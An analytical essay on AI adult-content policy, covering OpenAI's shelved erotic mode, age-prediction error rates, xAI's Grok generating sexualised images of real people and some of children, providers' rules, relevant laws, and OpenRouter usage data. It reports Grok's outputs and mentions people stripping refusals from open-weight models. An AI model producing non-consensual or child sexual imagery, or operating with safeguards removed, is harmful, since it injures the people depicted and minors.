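OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to retrain them to write it reliably. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes involving incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). People who remove an open-weight model's refusals rarely have to solve this problem, because they do not promise that the model will write some kinds of sexual content and refuse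 others.

Some investors saw too little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it was trying to win more business customers. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reported that investors had also seen xAI's Grok produce illegal sexual images of children.

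Most of these accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to two newspapers, so they don't show which objection was decisive. Publicly, OpenAI cited other priorities in early March and the need for research later that month. The investors' objection fits well with OpenAI's other moves that week, when it closed its video app, Sora, and turned towards tools for work.

People became attached to ChatGPT without an adult mode. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in 2025, nearly 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and Nolan reports that some users described losing a friend or a romantic partner. This makes the advisers' concern about attachment plausible, but it doesn't show how much sexual content would add. A ban on erotica also leaves most of this attachment in place, because a chatbot can be affectionate without being explicit.

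### What the 12% error rate means

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used to estimate a user's age as the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. When the prediction is uncertain, the under-18 rules apply. An adult wrongly placed under those rules can verify their age by taking a selfie or, in many countries, showing a government document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

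The Wall Street Journal reported that this system had at times taken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. It also reported that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Together these give:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors a week

The 12 million is an estimate of how many minors the system would have treated as adults if the error rate had applied to all of them. Many of them would never have asked for erotica, so fewer would have read it. The estimate may also overstate how many could have read it, because Altman had promised erotica for *verified* adults. If OpenAI had required an identity check from everyone, a wrong age prediction would not have been enough to get in. The Next Web says the company planned to rely on age prediction instead of firm identity checks, in which case the estimate is much more relevant.

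The figure could also be too low because it leaves out minors who borrow a parent's account or persuade an older friend to take the selfie. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has verified it, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, so the system would not detect a child who later took over the account.

The 12% figure may be out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes it as the rate "at one point" and gives no later figure. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

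Some outlets reported an error rate of about 10%, which The Next Web took to mean that one in ten *users* could be put in the wrong group. That is a different measure. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users under 18 and 800 million who are adults (an invented figure), and the system mistakes 5% of the adults for minors.

| Actual age | Treated as adults | Treated as under 18 |
|---|---|---|
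| Under 18 | 12 million | 88 million |
| 18 or over | 760 million | 40 million |

The system misjudges 52 million of the 900 million users, or 5.8%, but it misses 12% of the minors. These 12 million minors make up only 1.6% of the people it treats as adults. The system also mistakes 40 million adults for minors, and they would have to prove their age or accept a version made for teenagers.

OpenAI could let fewer minors through by mistaking more adults for minors. If a stricter setting missed only 4% of minors but misclassified 15% of adults, 4 million minors would get through and 120 million adults would have to prove their age. Some of those adults might switch to another chatbot rather than give a selfie to a company they have never heard of.

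Sorting users by age protects minors only if the rules for minors work. In August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it believed to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, which is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Two months later the charity Common Sense Media called the product unsafe. Its testers checked whether ChatGPT for Teens acted like a friend, warned parents of trouble and helped with learning, and found that it behaved much like the earlier version (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

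### xAI and the Grok images

xAI took the opposite approach to OpenAI. In 2025 it introduced companion characters for Grok, including Ani, a highly sexualised anime woman, without the long delay that OpenAI imposed on itself. The scandal that followed a few months later came from a different feature. In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people on request, and asked it to undress them or put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

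Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days and classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million.

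CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. That is 0.5% of the total, so the estimate must rest on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 18,500 and 27,500, and CCDH's use of AI to help classify the images adds uncertainty. "Sexualised" is also a wider category than "illegal". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the 23,000 as a minimum count of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's method does not support that reading, though even a much lower number would have been a serious failure.

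X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, but the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Several countries banned Grok. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found explicit images on the service.

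xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The company therefore had the right rule on paper, and a system that did not enforce it. X's safety team responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. But xAI ran the model and could have blocked the requests.

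Axios and others cite the Grok scandal as a reason for OpenAI's caution. But OpenAI's product was quite different, because adult mode was planned to launch with erotic text and no erotic images, voice or video. Grok's failure shows what can happen when a provider lets people edit photographs without adequate filters, but it provides little evidence about whether adults should be able to read an erotic story.

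### Three kinds of sexual content

Debates about adult modes often run together three things that call for different arguments.

The possible harms of erotic text about invented adults are to the reader, who may become dependent on it or use it compulsively, and to minors who get access. Unlike a faked photograph of a real person, the text doesn't victimize anyone it depicts. Adults can already buy similar material in a bookshop. The main differences are that a chatbot responds to the reader, retains what they have written and can keep producing new text indefinitely.

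**Sexual images of real people** harm people who are not users and have not consented. Checking the user's age does not protect them. A provider would have to verify that the person pictured consented, and it has no practical way to do this for millions of requests. The harm also continues after the image leaves the service, because other people can copy it.

**Child sexual abuse material** is illegal almost everywhere, and no benefit to users can justify it. The practical questions are how to detect it, prevent it and report offenders. OpenAI released a detection tool and support for investigators in November 2026, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Some countries also ban written sexual stories about children.

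A single conversation can move from one category to another. A role-play between adults may become a scene about a celebrity, or a user may reveal halfway through that a character is 15. OpenAI's engineers struggled with this kind of boundary. A provider that allows erotic text therefore needs a model that keeps to the permitted kind throughout a long exchange, which is harder than refusing at the first explicit word.

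The main closed providers agree about the second and third categories but differ over the first. The table gives their written rules, from Anthropic's policy of September 2025, Google's of December 2024 and the policy attached to Meta's Llama 4.

| Developer | Erotic text about adults | Sexual images of real people without consent | Sexual content involving children |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed in appropriate contexts; adult mode on hold | Banned | Banned |
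| Anthropic | Banned, including erotic chats | Banned | Banned |
| Google | Banned if made for sexual gratification, with exceptions for art and education | Banned | Banned |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No general ban | Covered by broader rules on illegal acts and impersonation | Banned |
| xAI | Allowed | Banned if pornographic | Banned |

OpenAI's entry combines its Model Spec with its *Usage policies* (2025), which prohibit sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. Anthropic's rule is the strictest, covering depictions of sex acts and content about fetishes or fantasies. Google leaves novelists more room, but someone still has to decide whether a scene exists for art or for gratification, even though many romance readers would say it serves both purposes.

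Meta's Llama policy applies to other people's products. It bans sexual solicitation and requires companies to check ages where the law demands it, but leaves them free to build erotic chatbots for adults. Meta controls its own assistant separately. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. A company's public policy can therefore differ a good deal from the instructions its staff use to train a model.

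### The displacement argument

The case for allowing erotic text depends partly on where people go when a provider refuses them. If they move to a service with weaker safeguards, the refusal may protect only the provider. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that a retreat by large companies would open the market to smaller, "less corporatized" ones. After OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's filters in 2023, some users turned to uncensored open-weight chatbots on their own computers, according to Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism*. Altered models have since become much easier to find and install.

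The argument becomes clearer as an inequality. Suppose a provider refuses a group of adults who each want to use it once. A share of them, *d*, moves to another service, where each use causes some average amount of harm. The others give up and cause none. If the provider had allowed the requests, all the adults would have stayed and used the closed service, and permission might have led to some extra use, *g*. Allowing the content lowers total harm only if:

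(1 + g) × harm per use on the closed service < d × harm per use elsewhere

In this invented example, each use causes 1 unit of harm on the closed service and 3 units elsewhere, and permission increases use by 25% (*g* = 0.25). The totals below are for 1,000 adults.

| Share who move (*d*) | Harm if the provider refuses | Harm if it allows | Less harmful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 × 3 = 600 | 1,250 × 1 = 1,250 | Refuse |
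| 0.6 | 600 × 3 = 1,800 | 1,250 × 1 = 1,250 | Allow |

The two policies cause equal harm when *d* is about 0.42, but that threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If permission doubled use instead of raising it by a quarter, allowing the content would cause 2,000 units of harm, and refusing would be better even if 60% of users moved. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a high *g*, since Altman had reportedly suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue.

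The inequality also shows why displacement is a poor argument for allowing sexual images of real people. A faked nude photograph harms the person in it about as much whichever model produced it. If harm per use is the same on both services, the condition becomes 1 + *g* < *d*, which can never hold because *d* cannot exceed 1, so refusing is always less harmful. The same is true of child abuse material, which providers must refuse by law anyway.

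For erotic text, the most doubtful assumption is that getting it elsewhere is more harmful. A companion app that rewards users for staying longer, checks nobody's age and keeps every conversation could well be worse than ChatGPT. An altered model on a home computer has no monitoring, but nobody profits from the user's dependence and no company holds a record that could leak. It may be less harmful than a hosted service for a stable adult who wants a private story, though someone in a crisis might be safer on a service that can recognise distress. An average would not show these differences. The people who move elsewhere are also probably the keenest users, and they may not resemble those who give up.

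The share *d* is also easy to overestimate. Many people use several chatbots, and some of those whom ChatGPT refuses were already using another one for erotica. They would be counted as having moved, even though the refusal didn't cause them to use the other chatbot. The share should include only people who use another service because of the refusal and would stop if the closed provider allowed the content. The 2023 example shows that *d* is above zero but gives almost no indication of its size.

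**Benefits to adults.** The inequality counts only harms, so it treats a refused adult who gives up as a pure gain, even if that person wanted to write a novel, explore a fantasy safely or ease a lonely evening. Suppose each use is worth 0.7 units to the user, wherever it happens. The net harm per use is then 0.3 units on the closed service and 2.3 elsewhere. When *d* is 0.2, refusing causes a net harm of 200 × 2.3, or 460 units, while allowing causes 1,250 × 0.3, or 375. Allowing therefore replaces refusing as the better policy, even though people's choices about where to go haven't changed. Someone who thinks adults should decide for themselves, as Altman suggested, may not want to put a number on the benefit.

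**Exposure of minors.** With the 12% error rate, a mode meant for adults can also reach children. Suppose that for every 1,000 adults who use it, 50 minors get in, and each suffers 12 units of harm. That adds 600 units to the total for allowing the content. When *d* is 0.6, this total rises from 1,250 to 1,850, slightly above the 1,800 for refusing. Only *additional* harm should count, since some of those minors would have found similar material anyway. The inequality also leaves out the possibility that a child whom ChatGPT refuses might move to an open-weight model.

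A provider may refuse to allow adult content even when allowing it would reduce total harm. OpenAI may face a lawsuit, regulatory action and bad publicity if a user comes to harm on ChatGPT, but not if the same user comes to harm with an altered model at home. Its investors therefore had good reason to count only the harm on ChatGPT, and the decision to shelve adult mode is weak evidence about which policy is better for users as a whole.

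### Which laws reach which models

Age-check and chatbot laws mostly regulate services, so whether a company runs the model for other people usually matters much more than whether the weights are public.

| Law | Closed chatbot | Company hosting an open-weight model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Covered if users share content, if it searches the web or if it produces pornographic images | Same tests | No service to regulate |
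| Texas age-check law | Applies only if more than a third of the material is sexual | Same test, which an erotic site would probably meet | Not covered |
| California's SB 243 | Covered if it works as a companion | Same test | No operator |
| Australian online safety codes | Covered if it can produce sexual content | Same test | No service to regulate |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Covered | Covered | Private use mostly outside the AI Act |

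The UK regulator Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It opened an investigation of X over the Grok images in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026). X is a social network, so the Act clearly applies to images that users share there. The Act was written mainly for platforms and search engines, so it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot that only exchanges messages with one person. Its rules on pornography also exclude text-only content, so OpenAI's text-only adult mode might have escaped the UK's main age-check duty, though a similar service with pictures would not.

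American law differs by state. Texas requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in June 2025. A general assistant like ChatGPT would probably stay below one-third even with an adult mode, but a site that sold only erotic role-play would exceed it. The rule therefore mainly affects the specialised companies that users might move to when a general assistant refuses them. If those companies comply, each use of their services does less harm, which weakens the displacement argument.

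California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't require age checks for everyone, and its sexual-content rule doesn't clearly cover an ordinary erotic story. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would require age verification and ban companion chatbots for minors.

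Australia's codes, which took effect for chatbots in March 2026, come closest to a direct rule for adult modes. They require services to check users' ages before letting them use a chatbot that can generate sexually explicit material. This duty also applies to hosts that use open-weight models or models trained by another company.

Rules on images of real people apply more widely, because they cover the image as well as the service. The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. A company could not avoid the ban by publishing the weights of such a tool, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to practices the Act bans. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.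 In September 2026, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images.

These laws still apply when someone makes the image at home. A person who uses a self-run model to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph and posts it can face prosecution, and the platform has to remove the image. Possessing child abuse images is a crime wherever they came from. But police normally learn of the offence only after the offender shares the image or is suspected of something else. A closed provider can refuse the request before any image exists.

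An adult who uses a self-run model to write erotic text at home breaks no law in most countries, and no company can ask a 15-year-old user for identification. Download sites could check ages before providing an altered model, but a child could still get a copy from someone else. Parents can restrict what a child installs on a computer, which is a more practical control for this kind of use than anything OpenAI could add to ChatGPT.

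## Usage logs

Whether a refusal protects anyone depends partly on how many adults switch to another model after being refused, and nobody has measured that. The best large record of which models people choose comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of open-weight and closed models through one account. Its logs show what people use each model for, but not why they chose it.

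### The OpenRouter study

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. Two of the five authors worked at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and the other three at OpenRouter. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in a16z's announcement, also titled *State of AI*, put the number of developers on the platform at more than five million. OpenRouter earns its money from customers who want many models, and the study concludes that such customers will probably predominate, so its counts are more trustworthy than its interpretations.

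The authors never saw what anyone wrote. They had records of the time, model, price and number of tokens for each request, and OpenRouter supplied the subject in four steps:

1. OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and answers, using only customers who had agreed to this in return for lower prices.
2. A Google text classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and gave it one or more labels, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1.
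3. OpenRouter dropped labels that scored below 0.5.
4. The authors grouped the remaining labels into broad categories. Role-play combined Google's labels for role-playing games, adult content and some kinds of creative dialogue.

Consistent labels began only in May 2025, so the findings on role-play cover about seven months.

This method probably undercounts sexual content. A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens, and the average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens by late 2025, so the classifier received about 4% of an average prompt. Chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with every message, starting with the character's description, so if a scene turns sexual at the fiftieth message, the classifier still receives only the opening. People who discuss sex with a chatbot may also be less willing than programmers to share their prompts for a discount.

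### Open-weight and Chinese shares in 2025

Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. The weekly share of Chinese open-weight models was as low as 1.2% in late 2024, neared 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13.0% over the year. Open-weight models from other countries averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged about 70%.

DeepSeek's open models processed 14.37 trillion tokens over the period, Alibaba's Qwen 5.59 trillion and Meta's Llama 3.96 trillion. At first, two DeepSeek models handled more than half of all open-weight tokens. By the end of 2025, no model handled more than a quarter.

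Use jumped when developers released strong open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed high after the first weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that people were using the models for real work and not just out of curiosity. That seems right, since people who only wanted to try a new model would have stopped within a few weeks.

### Role-play and sexual content

About 52% of open-weight tokens went to role-play, which includes interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters. Programming came next, with 15–20%. Meanwhile, closed models were losing their lead in role-play. The table gives each group's share of role-play tokens. The last figure is the total minus the other two.

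| Models | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | About 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight, from outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open-weight, from China | 8% | About 15% |

A chart caption in the study describes Chinese and other open-weight models as roughly level in role-play, which doesn't match these numbers. The fall in closed models' share appears in both the chart and the text.

Most of this role-play was not labelled as sexual. Across all models, open and closed, adult content made up 15.4% of role-play tokens, while nearly 60% carried the label for role-playing games and 15.6% the one for writers' resources. The study does not give the sexual share for open-weight models alone, but a rough calculation can bound it. If sexual content was equally common in role-play on both kinds of model, it made up about 8% of open-weight tokens:

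0.52 × 0.154 ≈ 0.08

At the other extreme, if every sexual role-play token went to open-weight models, which had 58% of role-play in late 2025, sexual content would have been about 27% (15.4 ÷ 58) of their role-play and 14% of all their tokens. The true figure could be higher than either estimate if the classifier missed many sexual scenes. It is also not entirely clear what the category contains, because Aubakirova and colleagues' web version lists adult content as a separate category while still reporting it as 15.4% of role-play.

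The 52% figure is a poor measure of demand for erotica, even allowing generously for missed sexual scenes, because people roleplaying detective or fantasy stories may have little use for an adult mode.

### Whether looser filters explain the shift

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for role-play because content filters restrict those models less. They did not observe refusals or follow people between models to find out why they switched. The explanation is plausible, but low prices and a change in who was using the platform could produce the same shares.

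Filters probably help explain why open-weight models are popular for role-play. Even people who rarely write sexual scenes may prefer a model that won't interrupt a violent battle or a dark plot. But filters could explain why the closed share fell so much in about half a year only if closed models had become stricter or users more bothered by refusals. OpenAI had loosened its written rules on erotica in February 2025, before the fall recorded in the study. The arrival of new open-weight models, some of them trained on dialogue and to keep characters consistent, better explains the timing.

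Price is a strong alternative explanation. Role-play was among the cheaper categories on OpenRouter, at or below the median of $0.73 per million tokens. A hobbyist who sends 100 messages a day, with 8,000 tokens in each request because the application resends the conversation, would use 24 million tokens a month. At the average prices customers paid, this would cost about $9 with DeepSeek V3 and $46 with Claude Sonnet 4. A hobbyist would notice that difference, though an employer paying for a programmer's use might not.

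Differences between users could also produce much of the pattern. Closed models' share can fall even if no one stops using them. Suppose people use closed models for 70 units of role-play and open-weight models for 30. If closed use stays at 70 while newcomers raise open-weight use to 97, the closed share drops from 70% to 42%, the same drop as in the study. Total role-play would have to grow by only two-thirds, while use of the whole platform roughly tripled between April and December 2025.

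Filters alone don't explain which models people used in role-play applications either. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looked at two popular ones. In SillyTavern, people used DeepSeek and Claude most, although Claude is closed, expensive and strict about sexual content. Shapes Inc relied mainly on two fast, cheap models, Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small open Llama model. Price therefore seems to have mattered more than filters at Shapes, while quality seems to have mattered more than either for many people in SillyTavern.

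People also used the two largest Chinese open-weight families very differently. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40–60% of Qwen's. Anyone can download either, so public weights alone do not lead people to use a model for role-play.

OpenRouter could test the filter explanation. With customers' consent, software could flag replies in which a model refused and check whether the customer then sent the same conversation to a different model. The switching rate would have to be compared with the rate after ordinary replies, because people switch models for many other reasons. The result would give a first estimate of the share of people who move, which the displacement inequality uses, but only for people who already have a hundred other models in the same menu.

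### New releases and multi-homing

Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, collected figures from OpenRouter's public pages every day from 11 January to 11 April 2025. Removing old models and merging duplicates left 249 models and 16,584 daily observations. Fradkin then compared the use of rival models before and after three releases.

| Release | What happened to the new model | What happened to other models |
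|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 February | Soon overtook every model in the comparison | No visible drop |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | Adopted quickly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell; DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no clear change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Adopted quickly, then grew more slowly | No clear change |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took demand mainly from its own predecessor, while the two Gemini models seem to have added new demand. This suggests that models don't all compete for the same users. Most Claude customers apparently wanted the next Claude rather than simply the best or cheapest model.

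Fradkin notes that the method assumes nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time, such as a large application joining OpenRouter, and that a release did not bring in people who had been using AI elsewhere. A developer who already bought Gemini directly from Google and then moved to OpenRouter would appear in the logs as new demand, even though the market had not grown. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free at first, with limits on how much each developer could use, so usage in its early months is weak evidence of how paying customers behave.

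All three cases are releases of new models, whereas a content ban makes an existing model less useful to some of its customers. Economists call the share of lost customers who go to a particular rival the diversion ratio. To estimate it for erotica, researchers would need to compare a closed model's use before and after its provider tightened or loosened the rules, and none of the three releases allows that comparison.

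Fradkin also found that many applications used several models at once, which economists call multi-homing. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code both relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also made substantial use of Gemini and DeepSeek. SillyTavern relied most on DeepSeek and Claude but also used many less common models. If individual people also use several models, it is easy to overestimate how many leave a model because of a refusal.

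However, an application can use several models even if each of its users uses only one. For example, half of SillyTavern's users might choose only Claude and the other half only DeepSeek. Fradkin had figures for applications but not for individual users, and only when an application was among a model's 20 biggest public customers.

Fradkin's figures also raise a doubt about the OpenRouter study. In the week before 11 April 2025, the coding tools Cline and Roo Code together used about 546 billion tokens, or some 31% of the platform's total at its rate of about 250 billion a day. Yet Aubakirova and colleagues put programming at roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025. The dates and methods do not match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that the classifier missed a lot of programming. If it also missed programming done with open-weight models, the 52% figure for role-play is too high.

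### Who stays and who comes back

To study loyalty, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped people by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many were still active later. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the people who first used Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and about 40% of those who first used Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. A steady loss of about 17% of the remaining users each month would produce that result.

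According to the paper, these models were the first to solve a problem that mattered to those customers, who then built their work around the models. That may be true, but people who adopt a model in its first weeks also tend to be keener than those who arrive later, and keen users could stay longer with any model. The two groups also had the best retention of many, and 60% of their members had still left within five months.

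Some of DeepSeek's users left and came back. Among people who first used R1 in April 2025, activity rose again around the third month, and it did the same around the second month for a group that started with a version of V3 in July. Aubakirova and colleagues call this a boomerang effect and believe that people tried alternatives and then found DeepSeek a better fit. They did not ask the people who returned, and a price change, a fault at another host or a decision by one popular application could have the same result.

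Return visits suggest that users displaced from a closed model by a refusal may not leave permanently. Someone might write erotica with DeepSeek in the evening and return to Claude for work the next morning. The figures for each model cannot show this switching because they don't include what a person used between visits.

A smaller log also suggests that some customers change models slowly. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests made in the last three months of 2025 to AI Ping, which tracks open-weight models across 29 hosts. Older versions of Qwen and DeepSeek stayed in use after their successors came out. Li and colleagues think businesses keep a version once they have tested it and adjusted their prompts to it, although the data do not follow individual customers between versions. They warn against reading their results as market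 shares.

### How much price matters

Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. On that basis, a model at half the price of another would have about 4% more use. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand is not very sensitive to price.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it compares different models. Better models usually cost more and attract more customers, which can hide the effect of price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but handled about one and a half times as many tokens. Fradkin points out that to measure price sensitivity properly, researchers would have to see how usage changes when a model's price changes but its quality stays the same.

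The platform's growth in 2026 shows how unreliable such comparisons are. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per paid token fell by 84% from early January to late November, while paid use grew 52-fold. If the lower price had caused all of this growth, demand would be about 35 times as sensitive to price as the 2025 figure implies. But new kinds of software arrived in the same months, so the lower price was clearly not the only cause.

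The small overall effect of price does not rule out price as the cause of the shift in role-play, because an average also hides differences between groups. The study describes hobbyists as very cost-sensitive and businesses with important work as willing to pay, so a role-play user could easily leave an expensive closed model over price even if a bank would not.

### Shares in late 2026

Open-weight models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. They handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. Most of the change came in the first half of 2026, since in June the investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to either kind, in *Competition is a discovery procedure*.

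By July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places for weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and together they account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). If that proportion held in November, those seven companies' models accounted for about three-fifths of all tokens on OpenRouter that month.

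News reports often compare Chinese and American models directly. The table's September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, its October figures from Chu's (2026) *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, and its November figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. All amounts are in trillions of tokens, and the last column is the rest of the total.

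| Week in 2026 | All models | Chinese | American | Not assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 (48%) | 21.8 (17%) | 44.0 (35%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 (50%) | 19.0 (11%) | 66.3 (39%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 (53%) | 19.2 (9%) | 79.6 (38%) |

The figures in the last column are large because the November comparison counts only the nine most used models, six Chinese and three American. The October figures probably also count only the most used models, since five Chinese models made up 81.8 of the 86.7 trillion tokens. More than a third of all tokens went to hundreds of less popular models, whose origins the reports do not give. The 9% for American models in November is therefore their share among the top nine models, not their share of all use.

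A single model can also change the platform's totals. In the week to 7 December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the next nine models combined, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. This was about 30 trillion (28%) fewer than the week before. A year earlier, all of OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in a week.

### Why token shares mislead

AI agents, which call a model many times to finish one job, sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier, but made only 21% of requests. These shares are approximate because OpenRouter classifies customers' access keys as agents or people from behavior such as the time between requests. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens because agents keep re-reading their instructions, files and earlier results. A request from a person carried about 3,500. Someone who sends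 100 role-play messages in an evening therefore uses about as many tokens as an agent does in four requests.

This makes the 52% figure for role-play unusable for 2026. At 52% of open-weight tokens, role-play would have come to about 0.9 trillion tokens a week in early December 2025. If the same people had kept writing the same amount, their role-play would have made up less than half a percent of open-weight tokens by late November 2026, so a falling share would not mean that people had lost interest.

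Tokens are also a poor guide to income. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money that customers spent on OpenRouter, with about a quarter of the tokens. A closed-model token therefore brought in roughly seven or eight times as much as an open-weight one. According to 凤凰网, customers' move to cheaper open-weight models explains 28% of the fall in the average price. The reuse of stored input explains another 33%. Chinese developers have a large lead in tokens but, as Yicai Global notes, have trouble turning it into revenue.

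Free offers inflate the count further. Dataconomy reported that Cline and at least one other developer tool gave away access to the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, which raised its token volume. In the week to 7 December 2026, a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth with 4.56 trillion tokens. The same use would have cost about $547,000 at $0.12 per million tokens, the average rate for agent use in early November. Many of those customers would surely have used less if they had had to pay.

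A promotion can change what people appear to use a model for as well as how much they use it. For most of 2025, programming often accounted for more than 80% of the tokens that xAI's models processed on OpenRouter. In late November, around the time some consumer applications began offering an xAI model free, role-play and other general uses grew noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to an influx of non-developers. xAI's looser rules, which allow erotic text, may also have contributed, but the same change had not occurred under those rules before the model was free.

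The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in November 2026 and published the new report a few weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026). Stripe gains from more online payments, including those agents make, so it has a reason to emphasise the growth of agents. The underlying counts are still the best public record of which hosted models developers choose.

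### From one platform to the whole market

OpenRouter's logs omit most AI use, and the omissions do not all push the shares in the same direction.

| Use that the logs leave out | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Makes closed models look less used than they are |
| Models that companies buy directly from closed developers or through large cloud providers | Mostly the same |
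| DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own apps and paid services | Makes Chinese models look less used |
| Open-weight models on a company's own servers | Makes open-weight models look less used |
| Open-weight models on home computers | The same, especially for small and altered models |

OpenRouter's share of language-model use is uncertain. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a talk-show summary, put it at 1–2% of the world's tokens in February 2026 and noted that the platform leans towards open-weight models by design. The source is weak and the platform has grown enormously since then, but even if its share were several times larger, most use would still be elsewhere.

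Suppose OpenRouter handles 2% of the world's tokens, and open-weight models have 10% of the rest (an invented figure). When open-weight models rise from 31% to 78% on OpenRouter, their share of the whole market rises only from 10.4% to 11.4%. OpenRouter's data could also miss a large shift in the market, since companies like Airbnb could move large amounts of work to open-weight models on their own servers, where OpenRouter wouldn't count the tokens.

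OpenRouter's users also differ from ordinary chatbot users. They have chosen to set up an account that lets them change models in seconds, and many are developers. An adult whose request ChatGPT refuses would first have to learn that such services exist. Even if half of OpenRouter's users switched models after a refusal, the share of ChatGPT users who did so could be very small. OpenAI's adult mode was meant for the ChatGPT app, and the logs contain no conversations from that app.

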